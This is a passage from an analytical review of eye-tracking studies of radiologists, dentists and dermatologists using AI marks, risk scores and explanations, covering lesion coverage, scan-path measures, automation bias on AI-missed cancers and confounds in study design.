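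The levels of coverage are not comparable because the two studies measured coverage differently. The chest readers covered a median of between 47% and 86% of the lungs, and the breast readers covered about a tenth of the breast. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into small squares and counted every square that the gaze path crossed, with a margin of 1.1 degrees, including squares the eye crossed between fixations. Gommers and colleagues counted only the area around fixations. Each measure can still show a change between readings with and without AI, so the difference in the direction of change needs another explanation.

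The timing of the marks probably explains how fast readers found the lesion. Their gaze reached it sooner when the box was already on the screen, but no sooner when they had to click for the mark. Something else seems to explain how much of the image they searched. A box shown from the start would be expected to narrow the search more than a marker that appears after the reader has already looked around, but coverage rose with the box and fell with the marker.

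Readers' expectations of the AI may have mattered more. Matsumoto's readers knew that the AI would leave one lesion in five unmarked, which gave them good reason to keep searching. Gommers's readers had a more accurate system and a risk category for the whole examination. Unlike a box on a nodule, a low risk category is a reason to stop searching.

Reading time is also part of the explanation, because the gaze can cover more of the image in a longer reading. Each chest reader's median path length divided by the median reading time was between 525 and 560 pixels per second without boxes, and between 530 and 635 with them. Their gaze travelled only slightly faster with the boxes, so most of the longer path, and probably much of the extra coverage, came from the longer reading. In the mammography study, total reading time stayed about the same, so a longer look at the lesion left less time for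 everything else.

The chest radiologists may have read for longer with the boxes because of the order of the sessions. All three read with the boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. They may have been slower in the first session because the task was new, and quicker in the second because they were used to it or partly remembered the images. This alone would produce longer readings, longer paths and higher coverage with the boxes, even if the boxes had no effect.

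Something besides the boxes may have changed between the two sessions. On the 48 radiographs with neither a lesion nor a box, one radiologist wrongly reported a lesion in 13 during the first session and 3 during the second, and another went from 6 to 2. They may have searched harder in the first session because they knew that the AI missed lesions, or they may have been more cautious at the start. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required half the readers to begin without boxes.

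Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, used the opposite order, with AI last, and put no marks on the image. Eight residents and medical students read the same 35 bedside chest radiographs in three sessions. They typed a free-text report in the first session, filled in a template of listed findings in the second, and in the third corrected a template that an AI had filled in. The plain radiograph appeared beside the report on the screen. Time per radiograph fell from 88 to 37 to 25 seconds, and fixation time on the radiograph fell from 18.2 to 11.3 to 7.6 seconds. Agreement with a panel of six expert radiologists (a weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.58, 0.60 and 0.71, and the AI alone reached 0.81. No gaze measure differed significantly between the empty and AI-filled templates. With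 either template, readers concentrated on the regions it covered and gave less attention to the tops of the lungs, so a form can narrow a search without any mark on the image. Khoobi and colleagues argue that practice had little effect, since accuracy did not improve until AI was added. But their readers were fastest in the last session, with AI, and Matsumoto's readers were also faster in their last session, without it, so practice could have contributed to both results.

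In the chest study, the boxes most likely led readers to fixate on lesions earlier. If readers had learned or remembered where the lesions were, they should have looked at them sooner in the second session, but they looked at them later. Practice may even have hidden part of the boxes' effect. It is much less certain that the boxes caused the rise in coverage.

### The reader who followed the boxes

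The averages also combine three radiologists who used the boxes in very different ways. Matsumoto and colleagues report results for each one, and the table below converts their percentages of correct answers into numbers of images. Each pair of figures gives the result without boxes first, then the result with them. The time and coverage figures are medians for images with a correctly boxed lesion.

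| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time (seconds) | 10.2 → 14.6 | 4.4 → 5.2 | 8.6 → 13.2 |
| Time on the lesion (seconds) | 1.2 → 2.2 | 0.4 → 1.1 | 1.3 → 3.3 |
| Lung coverage | 68.0% → 85.5% | 46.8% → 52.9% | 62.4% → 73.9% |
| Correctly boxed lesions found, of 96 | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Lesions found in images with no box, of 12 | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
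| Wrong boxes followed in lesion-free images, of 12 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Radiologist 2 read about twice as fast as the others even without boxes, covered the least lung, and followed 8 of the 12 wrong boxes on lesion-free images. The other two followed one each. In the 12 images where the AI left a lesion unmarked, Radiologist 2 found 8 of the lesions unaided but only 2 with the AI on. The overall sensitivity figures imply that in the 12 images where the box was in the wrong place, this reader found 8 of the real lesions unaided and none with the boxes.

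With boxes, Radiologist 2 had a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 81.7%, close to the boxes' own 80% for each. This reader's answers had become almost a copy of the AI's, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. The gaze measures alone suggest mild guidance instead, because time on the lesion and lung coverage both rose with the boxes. Those measures come from images where the box was right, so they can't show how this reader looked at the images where it was wrong. Still, this reader's results show that increased lung coverage on images with correct boxes doesn't protect against overreliance when the box is wrong.

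With three readers, the data can only suggest that fast readers who search little are the ones who follow wrong marks. Any other trait that set Radiologist 2 apart would fit the results equally well, and there was at least one, a tendency to see lesions where there were none. Radiologist 2 called 17 of the 48 lesion-free, unmarked radiographs abnormal, while the other two readers called 3 and 2 abnormal. Someone who readily mistakes a rib crossing for a lesion will also readily agree with a box around one. On the 12 lesion-free images that had carried a wrong box in the first session, Radiologist 2 still made five errors in the second session, when there were no boxes.

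The boxes did improve Radiologist 2's specificity, from 63.3% to 81.7%. This reader took the absence of a box as a sign that nothing was wrong, and so made only one false report on the 48 unmarked normal images. The same habit led to the missed lesions. Specificity fell for the other two readers, from 95.0% to 76.7% and from 96.7% to 86.7%, mostly because they made false reports on images with no box. An average across the three readers would have hidden these opposite changes.

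### The order in which readers look

Coverage measures the area a reader's gaze crossed and ignores the order. Radiology trainees often learn to read a chest radiograph in a fixed order so that they don't forget a region, and a coloured mark in the upper lung could lead them to break that order. *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Belde, Kapaj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI marks disturb this routine. Six novice residents and six expert cardiothoracic radiologists read 50 chest radiographs in three conditions: before AI, with AI and after AI. The AI was AI-Rad Companion, a commercial product that added visual annotations and confidence scores.

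To compare scan paths, Belde and colleagues laid a 7 × 7 grid over the image and recorded the sequence of cells that the fixations fell in. A scan path then becomes a string of letters, and researchers can compare two strings with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Longer strings allow more edits, so researchers normalise the distance, commonly by dividing it by the length of the longer string:

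$$d(a,b) = \frac{\mathrm{lev}(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

The distance is 0 for identical paths and 1 for paths with nothing in common. For example, a simplified chest might have five regions: the upper right lung (A), the lower right lung (B), the heart (C), the lower left lung (D) and the upper left lung (E). A resident might look at them in the order ABCDE on one radiograph and ACDBE on the next. Turning the first string into the second takes two edits, deleting the B and inserting it again after the D. Dividing by the length of the longer string (here both have five letters) gives a distance of 2/5 = 0.4. A reader who follows the same routine on every image will have low distances, and Belde and colleagues treat such viewing as systematic.

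The novices' scan paths became much less similar with the AI, and they stayed less systematic after the AI was removed. The experts showed no significant change in any condition. Belde and colleagues conclude that AI exposure may interfere with search habits that trainees are still forming, while experts fit the AI into a routine they already have. The study had only six experts, so it could have missed a modest change in them, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

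The edit distance doesn't show whether the novices were looking *worse*, because it can be larger for a harmless change in order than for a dangerous omission. In the simplified chest, a resident who normally reads in the order ABCDE might once read in reverse, EDCBA. The resident still looks at all five regions, but turning one string into the other takes four edits, so the distance is 0.8. If the same resident skips the heart and reads ABDE, that takes one edit and the distance is only 0.2, but the resident misses the nodule behind the heart.

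Marks can also raise the distance without harming the search. Suppose the AI marks something in the upper left lung, and the resident looks there first and then follows the usual routine, so the path is EABCDE. Its distance from ABCDE is 1/6, or about 0.17, although the resident skipped nothing. Because the marks are in different places on different images, these detours make the paths less alike from one image to the next. Differences in length also raise the distance. If a resident makes 20 fixations on an unmarked radiograph and 40 on a marked one, the distance is at least 0.5, however similar the order.

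The "before", "with" and "after" readings can only come in that order, so practice may also explain some of the change. By the last readings, a resident who has grown more familiar with the task may drop a beginner's checklist and go straight to whatever looks odd. A comparison group of novices who read the radiographs three times without AI would show how much of the change happens anyway.

The result is a good reason to study AI displays in training, but it doesn't yet show that they harm trainees. That would require evidence that novices missed more lesions when they read less systematically. The clearest warning sign would be a novice who repeatedly skips the same unmarked regions. Recording which regions novices look at and which lesions they miss would reveal this more directly than the order of their fixations.

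### Dentists who could switch the marks on and off

*Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems* (Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues, 2024) tracked the gaze of 22 dentists as they looked for caries (tooth decay) on bitewings, which are radiographs of the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth. The dentists chose when to see the AI's marks, whereas in the chest studies the reading condition determined whether marks were shown. When a dentist switched the AI on, it coloured suspected caries and existing restorations directly on the radiograph. A map of the teeth and a list of findings were to the right. The colours marked objects that the AI had detected, so this was an overlay but not a saliency heatmap.

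Each dentist read 20 bitewings, drawn at random from a pool of 140, and had the AI available for ten of them, chosen by drawing slips of paper from an envelope. Each dentist therefore saw different images with and without the AI. This makes the comparison noisier than a fully paired one, because a dentist could by chance get the harder teeth with the AI. However, the design was meant to show no dentist the same image twice, and randomly mixing the conditions spread any practice effect over both. Five dentists did examine one image twice by mistake, and Castner and colleagues discarded the first viewing because it was too short.

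All the dentists used the AI when they had it. On average, they first switched it on after 47 seconds, or 44% of the way through viewing the image, and kept it on for about a quarter of the viewing time. They switched it on an average of 8.4 times per image, with a range across dentists from about once to almost 20 times. Castner and colleagues conclude that the dentists used the AI as a second reviewer, first examining the image themselves and then probably checking what they had found.

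That fits the averages, but the start times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points around the mean of 44%. In some readings, the dentist turned the AI on almost at once. The repeated switching also suggests that dentists did more than check the AI once at the end. A dentist who turns the colour off and on again may be comparing the tooth with and without it, which is one way to see the tissue that the overlay covers. Li and colleagues' residents used their heatmap switch in a similar way.

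When the AI was available, the dentists looked longer at the panels around the bitewing radiograph, but their viewing of the radiograph itself changed less. They spent a median of 5.5 seconds on the panels with the AI and 2.3 seconds without it. Fixation time on the radiograph was 54 seconds with the AI and 49 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The length of individual fixations hardly differed. Total time per image was 109 seconds with the AI and 87 without, but this difference was not significant either (P = 0.07) because times varied so much between dentists.

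Much of the gaze on the panels moved back and forth between the list of findings and the bitewing. With the AI, Castner and colleagues counted 912 transitions from the list to the bitewing and 896 in the other direction, compared with 131 and 127 without it. Across the readings they analysed, this averages about five transitions in each direction per image with the AI and fewer than one without it. Some increase was inevitable, because the panel contained nothing to read without the AI.

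Castner and colleagues treat these moves to the side of the screen mainly as a drawback because each one interrupts an efficient visual search. They suggest placing the switch and the findings closer to the radiograph. But a dentist who reads "caries" in the list and then looks at the tooth is doing what someone checking the AI's answer should do. A display that made these moves unnecessary might save time but also remove the checking. There is no sign in the project's performance results that the interruptions did harm. In an earlier report on the trial, which Castner and colleagues cite, dentists with the AI detected more caries without losing specificity.

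The transition counts pool the AI's right and wrong findings, so they don't show whether the dentists were checking the AI's answer or merely reading it off. That would require knowing what they did when the AI was wrong, which was fairly often, since an earlier evaluation found a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 75%. The dentists also chose when to turn the overlay on. If they did so mainly for teeth they were unsure about, a difference in gaze between "on" and "off" could come from the difficulty of the tooth and not from the overlay.

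## What readers look at when the AI mark is missing or wrong

If the AI leaves a lesion unmarked, readers can find it only by searching the image themselves. Researchers therefore plant errors in their test cases and compare how often readers find the same unmarked lesions with and without the AI. If readers miss more of them with the AI on, they are probably relying on the display instead of inspecting the image.

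An AI can cause such a miss in more than one way. On the radiograph with two nodules, the mark on the upper nodule could keep the reader's attention away from the nodule behind the heart. On a radiograph with no marks, the reader could take the lack of marks to mean there are no lesions. In the chest radiograph study by Matsumoto and colleagues, the fastest reader missed more of the unboxed lesions with the AI on, but the main gaze analysis left those images out.

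### Untrained observers and unmarked targets

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tracked the gaze of 47 untrained observers in two experiments as they searched for a target hidden in grainy visual noise. For some observers, a CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless items. The others saw no marks.

In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. They improved performance overall, but observers missed unmarked targets more often than they missed equivalent targets without CAD. In the second, the marks were meant to help observers tell whether an item was a target. They did not improve performance overall, but they also did not significantly increase misses of unmarked targets. Observers with CAD looked at a smaller share of the search area in both experiments, so this change in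 gaze did not always come with a significant rise in misses.

Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, found a similar split when the marks appeared only after an unaided search. They asked 52 non-experts to search 100 synthetic images for clusters of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer. Observers covered less of each image in the unaided search when they knew that marks would follow. They found more of the marked targets, but the difference for unmarked targets was not significant. They may have used the second look, after the marks appeared, to make up for searching less of the image the first time.

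These experiments show that marks can make people search less of an image, but it's less clear how much this would affect what a clinician finds. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review (Wu and Wolfe, 2019), describes looking at less of the image as a hallmark of growing expertise, because experts learn where lesions don't occur. Artificial noise has no anatomy to learn from. A radiologist who relies on marks might skip only the least promising tissue, and so miss less than an untrained observer would. But some current products also assign a risk category to the whole examination, which could reduce the search further.

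### Screening readers and the cancers that the AI missed

Researchers at the University of Nottingham ran the test with 10 clinicians who read for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI from Lunit. An eye tracker recorded their gaze both times. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) described the study in a conference abstract, *Automation bias in action*, and the full article followed in *Radiology* in July 2026.

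The AI gave suspicious regions a score from 0 to 100 and displayed those that scored 10 or more. In an example that AuntMinnie reproduces, the marks are polygons drawn on the mammogram with their scores. The display had no heatmap and gave no reasons.

The researchers deliberately included many of the AI's mistakes. Of the 40 cancers, the AI marked 26 and missed 14. Of the 20 cases without cancer, it put false marks on 14 and left 6 unmarked.

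For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity was 71% (about 10 cancers) without AI and 39% (between 5 and 6) with it. The readers were experienced and had seen the same images six weeks earlier, so any memory of the first round should have helped them in the second.

Readers' gaze changed much less than their answers. On these cases, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (P = 0.03). This is a difference of less than one fixation over 25 seconds, the median reading time AuntMinnie gives for cases with no marks.

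The fixation rates are also surprisingly low. Wu and Wolfe put the normal rate of voluntary eye movements at about four per second, roughly eight times as high. The study's fixations lasted about half a second each, so at 0.47 per second they would fill only about a quarter of the reading time. The count probably left out much of the readers' gaze, such as short fixations or those outside certain areas, so it is a poor guide to how much of the breast they searched.

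Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that reduced search effort and fewer pauses led to undetected lesions. The radiologist Filippo Pesapane goes further in a commentary, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that the eye-tracking data "explained the mechanism". The measured changes in eye movements are too small to support this explanation. If readers had only made 6% fewer fixations, spread over the breast as before, they should have missed only slightly more cancers, yet their sensitivity fell by almost half. Either their gaze moved away from the cancers in particular, or they looked at the cancers and judged them differently.

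### False marks in the same study

On the 14 cancer-free cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers unexpectedly did better with the AI than without it. Median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning the typical reader correctly cleared 3 of these cases unaided and 5 or 6 with the false marks on the screen.

The typical reader wrongly flagged 8 or 9 of the 14 cases, a specificity of 39%, although Hall's summary for radiologists says that readers maintained good specificity and calls false marks comparatively low-risk. These were evidently difficult cases that readers found suspicious even without a mark.

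The scores may explain the improvement. In AuntMinnie's example, a normal mammogram carried two marks with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, and two did with AI. A reader who already had doubts about a region could take a score of 35 out of 100 as a sign of low suspicion. That reader would be accepting the AI's score, although the researchers would count this as rejecting a false mark. Matsumoto's boxes had no scores, which might be why one of the chest readers followed most of the wrong ones.

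Fixations on the falsely marked cases averaged 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie reports this result for the missed cancers, but the abstract reports it for the false marks. So do Taib and colleagues in Hall's report, where they describe a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. The 0.02-second difference only weakly supports that description. If the description is right, the readers didn't clear these cases by inspecting the false marks more carefully, as the guidance hypothesis predicts.

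A simpler possible explanation for both sets of results is that readers became less willing to call any case suspicious, which would make them miss more cancers but wrongly flag fewer healthy women. All ten readers had the AI in the second round, so such a shift could have come from the AI or from having done the task before. General reluctance would also lower sensitivity for the 26 correctly marked cancers, so those cases can be used to check for it. Taib and colleagues found that fixations changed only when the AI was wrong, which is some evidence against a general change between the rounds. But with only six clean, cancer-free cases, they would have had difficulty detecting a change in that group.

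### Whether readers looked at the cancers they missed

To find out how the AI causes misses, researchers need to know whether the reader's gaze reached each unmarked cancer. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes the rule that Kundel and Nodine used for lung nodules. They counted a miss as a search error if gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which is about 3 cm on a screen viewed from 60 cm. If gaze did come that close, they counted the miss as a recognition error when it stayed there for less than 600 milliseconds and a decision error when it stayed longer. About 25% of the misses were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors.

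A paired study with planted errors can apply this rule to cancers that a reader finds without AI but misses with it. Suppose a reader finds 10 cancers without AI, but only 5 of them with an AI that marks none of the 10. The reader's gaze on the five missed cancers can then be compared between the two rounds. If the reader looked at all five without AI but only one with it, the AI interfered with the search. If the reader spent two seconds on each of them in both rounds, the AI changed the judgement. If the reader looked at the same places but for less time with AI, that would point to a problem with recognition.

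The Nottingham results don't allow this comparison, because fixation rate and duration were measured over whole cases, not on the cancers. The results are consistent with a less thorough search, but equally with a change in judgement, since someone who accepts an empty display as an all-clear might also look around less. Drew and colleagues' first experiment is better evidence for search errors, because coverage fell and misses of unmarked targets rose. But the second experiment shows that lower coverage doesn't necessarily lead to more misses.

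Research on readers without AI gives some reason to suspect that trained readers look at many of the lesions they miss. Radiologists who find one abnormality are prone to miss another in the same image, and something similar might happen when an AI mark points to only one of two lesions. The review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports that radiologists who miss a second abnormality have usually looked at it. It cites a study in which readers had fixated on about 90% of the targets they missed, and recognition errors were more common when the image contained more than one target.

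The balance between search and recognition errors also depends on the type of lesion. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of X-ray slices, readers missed masses mostly through recognition errors but missed microcalcifications equally often through search and recognition errors. An AI that misses mainly faint masses could therefore cause a different kind of error from one that misses calcifications, even if readers trusted both equally.

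The 2.8-degree limit is approximate, because people can sometimes detect things further from the point of gaze. Wu and Wolfe cite an experiment in which chest radiographs were shown for about as long as one fixation, and detection of nodules fell by half when they were 5 degrees from the point of gaze. Some readers would therefore have noticed a nodule that counts as never looked at under the 2.8-degree rule.

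### Remedies for each kind of miss

If the AI causes search errors, the remedy has to get readers to look at more of the image. Pesapane advises readers to interpret the image themselves before opening the AI output. Du-Crow's result suggests a limit to this advice, since people may search less thoroughly when they know help is coming.

A computer could also use an eye tracker to warn readers about regions they haven't looked at. Readers can't easily keep track of this themselves. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people who had searched a scene for three seconds were no better at recalling where they had looked than at guessing where someone else might have looked. But the computer would have to avoid warning about regions that an expert can safely skip. Evidence that simple feedback helps is also lacking, and one study found that it didn't (*Simple eye-movement feedback during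 visual search is not helpful*).

These warnings would not help a radiologist who had already looked at the cancer and dismissed it. One way to prompt that reader to reconsider is to track their gaze and point out places they looked at for a long time but didn't report. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that performance improved by 16% when readers of chest radiographs got a second look with this kind of feedback. The method suits decision errors better than recognition errors, in which the reader looks away from the lesion too soon to trigger an alert.

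If readers dismiss a cancer because the AI hasn't marked it, they also need to know how little a missing mark may mean. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), a conference report, describes a proposed AI that indicates how reliable its own reading of a mammogram is. Sensitivity was 93% when it was used, but that figure doesn't show whether readers found more of the cancers that the AI had missed. Dratsch, who led an earlier mammography experiment on automation bias without gaze data, suggested that making users feel accountable for their own decisions helps, according to RSNA.

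Taib and colleagues recommend changing the AI instead, by setting its threshold so that it misses fewer cancers. This would help whatever the cause of the misses, because readers would have to find fewer lesions unaided. It would also put more marks on the screen, which could slow reading. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, although some of that difference may be because the cases with more marks were harder. More marks might also make unmarked tissue seem safer, and these data cannot rule that out.

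### Error rates in test sets and in ordinary screening

The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 Nottingham cases, far more often than a radiologist would see in practice, so the study may exaggerate the danger.

Much of the gap arises because cancer is rare in screening. Imaging Technology News (2025) reports on an AI that flagged 74.4% of cancers in a real screening population when only its "elevated risk" category counted as positive. It missed about one cancer in four, compared with about one in three in the Nottingham set. Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), uses a cancer prevalence of about 0.4% for North American screening. At these rates, a reader would see a cancer that the AI had missed in about one in 1,000 examinations, compared with about one in four in the Nottingham set.

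The experiment can't be used to estimate the total number of missed cancers in a screening programme, but it measures something else: how much sensitivity readers lose once the AI has missed a cancer. The total effect depends on both. If the AI marks a share $s$ of cancers, readers gain $g$ in sensitivity on the marked ones and lose $l$ on the unmarked ones, then the overall change is

$$\Delta = s\,g - (1-s)\,l$$

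If $l$ is the Nottingham loss of 32 percentage points and the AI marks 74.4% of cancers, readers have to gain 11 points on the marked cancers to break even. The same AI flagged 94.0% of cancers when "intermediate risk" also counted as positive. A gain of 2 points would then be enough, but the AI would also flag 41.8% of all examinations. AI marks can therefore help overall despite a large loss on unmarked cancers, provided that the AI misses few cancers.

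The loss could be larger or smaller in practice. Readers who see the AI perform well for months have less reason to be suspicious of it than readers who meet an error in every second case. In an editorial on the study, quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital test its system regularly on its own patients. According to research cited in *The message matters*, even expert mammographers are also more likely to miss cancers when cancer is rare, as it is in ordinary screening. Both points suggest that an experiment with so many AI errors could understate the loss.

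But the Nottingham readers had little experience with AI, and regular users might learn which cancers it tends to miss. Researchers could test the effect of the error rate by giving different groups of readers the same unmarked cancers among different numbers of correct AI results. If the loss grows as errors become rarer, the artificial error rate makes the danger look smaller than it is.

Results from real screening are reassuring about AI's overall effect. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of 105,934 women by Jessie Gommers, who led the mammography study with markers on request, and her colleagues. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI-supported screening and 73.8% with standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each examination. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval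 cancers, which are found between screening rounds, affected 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The trial compared two whole screening procedures, so its readers may still have missed some unmarked cancers that they would have found without AI. Researchers could check for this by running the same AI on the control group's mammograms afterwards. They could then take the cancers that the AI failed to mark and compare how many the radiologists had found in each group.

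## Dermatologists' gaze with explained and unexplained AI diagnoses

The marks in the mammography and chest radiograph studies showed where the AI suspected a lesion but not why. A dermatologist looking at a close-up of a skin lesion has much less searching to do, because it usually fills the middle of the picture. The hard part is deciding whether it is a melanoma, the cancer behind most skin cancer deaths, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. An AI display can help here mainly by changing how the dermatologist judges the lesion, so explaining the diagnosis may matter more than marking the location.

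Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images twice while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis the first time and also saw an explanation of it the second time.

### What the explanation contained

Each image was a photograph taken through a dermatoscope, an illuminated magnifying lens. In the first phase, the dermatologists saw it with the AI's diagnosis, "melanoma" or "nevus". In the second phase, they also saw a sentence naming a visual feature and an outline around the part of the lesion where the system had detected it. One such feature was "pseudopods or radial lines at the lesion margin", meaning finger-like projections or streaks that ran only part of the way around the edge.

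The outline shown to the dermatologists was based on a heatmap, which they did not see. The group had designed this display for an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024). Two dermatologists who advised on the design rejected coloured heatmaps because the colour hid the lesion and they had to keep switching back to the plain image. The researchers therefore computed a Grad-CAM map for each feature and drew a polygon around its highest values. Displays that name features are less common than purely visual ones. The systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explained AI for skin cancer, of which 17 used image-based explanations and 8 used text based on concepts familiar to dermatologists.

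To train the system, 14 dermatologists who knew the correct diagnoses annotated 3,611 images. They chose the relevant features from a fixed list and outlined where each one was. The network learned to name the features and to produce heatmaps that matched the outlines. The researchers measured the match with the Dice coefficient, which for two regions $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

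If the heatmap covers 4 cells, the outline covers 6 and they share 3, the coefficient is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. A perfect match scores 1, and training penalised any lower score.

Clinicians often list different features for the same lesion. In the earlier study, pairs of clinicians averaged only 0.28 on the same coefficient, and the AI and the clinicians scored 0.27. If one person lists three features and another lists four, with one in common, they score 2/7, or about 0.29. An explanation will therefore often name a feature that the reader would not have chosen, even when the reader agrees with the diagnosis.

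The earlier system derived its diagnosis directly from the features, calling a lesion a melanoma if it detected at least two melanoma features. For the gaze study, Chanda and colleagues added a separate output for the diagnosis so that the network could also learn from images without annotated features. This probably made the diagnoses more accurate, but it seems to have weakened their connection to the explanations. The network could now call a lesion a melanoma because of something other than the feature that the sentence presents as the reason.

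### A gain of less than half an image

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A dermatologist who recognises 6 of 8 melanomas (75% sensitivity) and 7 of 8 nevi (87.5% specificity) has a balanced accuracy of 81.25%. The measure is most useful when one diagnosis is much rarer than the other. Only about 22% of the lesions in the full dataset were melanomas, so someone who called every lesion a nevus would be right about 78% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The dermatologists' sets each had 8 melanomas and 8 nevi, so balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy for these sets, and each correct diagnosis adds 6.25 percentage points.

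The dermatologists' mean balanced accuracy was 79.9% when the AI gave only a diagnosis and 82.7% when it also gave an explanation. The gain of 2.8 points amounts to about one more correct answer for every two dermatologists. It was statistically significant (P = 0.013), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.0 points. Results improved for 34 dermatologists, worsened for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

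A gain this small could have other causes. Everyone saw the explanations second, at least two weeks after diagnosing the same images in the same order, so practice might have produced some or all of it. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, but it comes from radiology and doesn't rule out an effect of practice. The study also used only 48 images, divided among three groups of readers, so a few unusually helpful explanations could have raised the average. The significance test accounts for chance in the choice of dermatologists but not in the choice of images. All the lesions had looked suspicious enough for a biopsy, whereas most lesions in a clinic are clearly benign.

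Chanda and colleagues found no correlation between years of experience and the gain from explanations (−0.08, P = 0.55). However, they had experience data for only 61 of the 76 dermatologists. The preprint, which Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) posted under the same title, gives the averages for these 61:

| Experience | Dermatologists | Plain diagnosis | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
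| 1–3 years | 12 | 81.8% | 83.9% |
| 3–5 years | 14 | 81.3% | 83.9% |
| 5–10 years | 13 | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| Over 10 years | 22 | 80.0% | 80.4% |

These dermatologists gained only about 1.6 points on average. For the overall average to reach 2.8, the 15 others must have gained an average of about 7.5 points, and together they account for more than half of the total improvement. The analysis of experience therefore leaves out the people who seem to have benefited most.

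### Higher trust without a clear gain in accuracy

The earlier study included a phase without AI and asked clinicians how much they trusted the system, but it did not track their eyes. The 116 participants who finished the study diagnosed 15 images (one was a repeat), first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the explanation as well. Mean balanced accuracy was 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the plain diagnosis and 73.2% with the explanation. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second was not (P = 0.34).

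Trust and confidence rose much more clearly, with explanations raising clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own decisions by 12.3% compared with the plain diagnosis. Clinicians also agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, although this could be due to chance. The order of the phases was fixed here too, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing the images a third time.

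The explanations also showed clinicians whether the evidence for a feature was strong or weak, but this had no apparent effect on their trust. On a scale from 1 to 10, mean trust was 6.95 when the system had strong evidence for at least one feature and 6.96 when it didn't. If clinicians had used this information to decide when to rely on the AI, trust should have been lower for the uncertain cases. Trust was somewhat higher when the AI named the same melanoma features as the clinician (a correlation of 0.23).

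Chanda and colleagues offer several reasons why explanations improved accuracy in the later study but not in the earlier one. The later classifier was more accurate, the display showed only the explanation in which the system was most confident, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence. These are all plausible, but the difference may not need explaining. Accuracy rose by 0.9 points in the earlier study and 2.8 points in the later one. Chance could easily produce that difference, and a true gain of one or two points would fit both studies.

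The evidence on experience is also mixed. In the earlier study, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy benefited slightly more from explanations, while those who rarely used it became less accurate. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) described research led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on several kinds of explanation in dermatology. The benefits and risks again varied with the user's expertise.

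### Fixations with and without explanations

The gaze study counted the total number of fixations per image. These are the averages for cases in which the dermatologist's final diagnosis agreed or disagreed with the AI's:

| | Plain diagnosis | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All readers, agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| All readers, disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| Webcam group, agreed | 8.2 | 9.8 |
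| Webcam group, disagreed | 13.4 | 17.1 |
| Dedicated tracker group, agreed | 19.4 | 22.6 |
| Dedicated tracker group, disagreed | 24.9 | 28.7 |

Over all cases, the explanation added about 2.5 fixations. Practice should have reduced the count in the second phase, so the increase probably came from the explanation. At an average of 0.31 seconds each, the extra fixations amount to about three quarters of a second.

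That is very little time for the extra material on the screen. The example sentence about pseudopods has 22 words, and reading it carefully would take far more than two or three fixations. Either the dermatologists skimmed the explanations, or they read them and looked less at the lesion. The second would be a form of substitution, but the published totals don't separate fixations on the lesion from fixations on the explanation, so we can't tell which happened. *When Eye-tracking Meets AI in Dermatology* (2024), a blog post by RealEye, the company that supplied the webcam software, claims that the dermatologists looked longer at the areas containing explanations, but the paper reports no such measurement.

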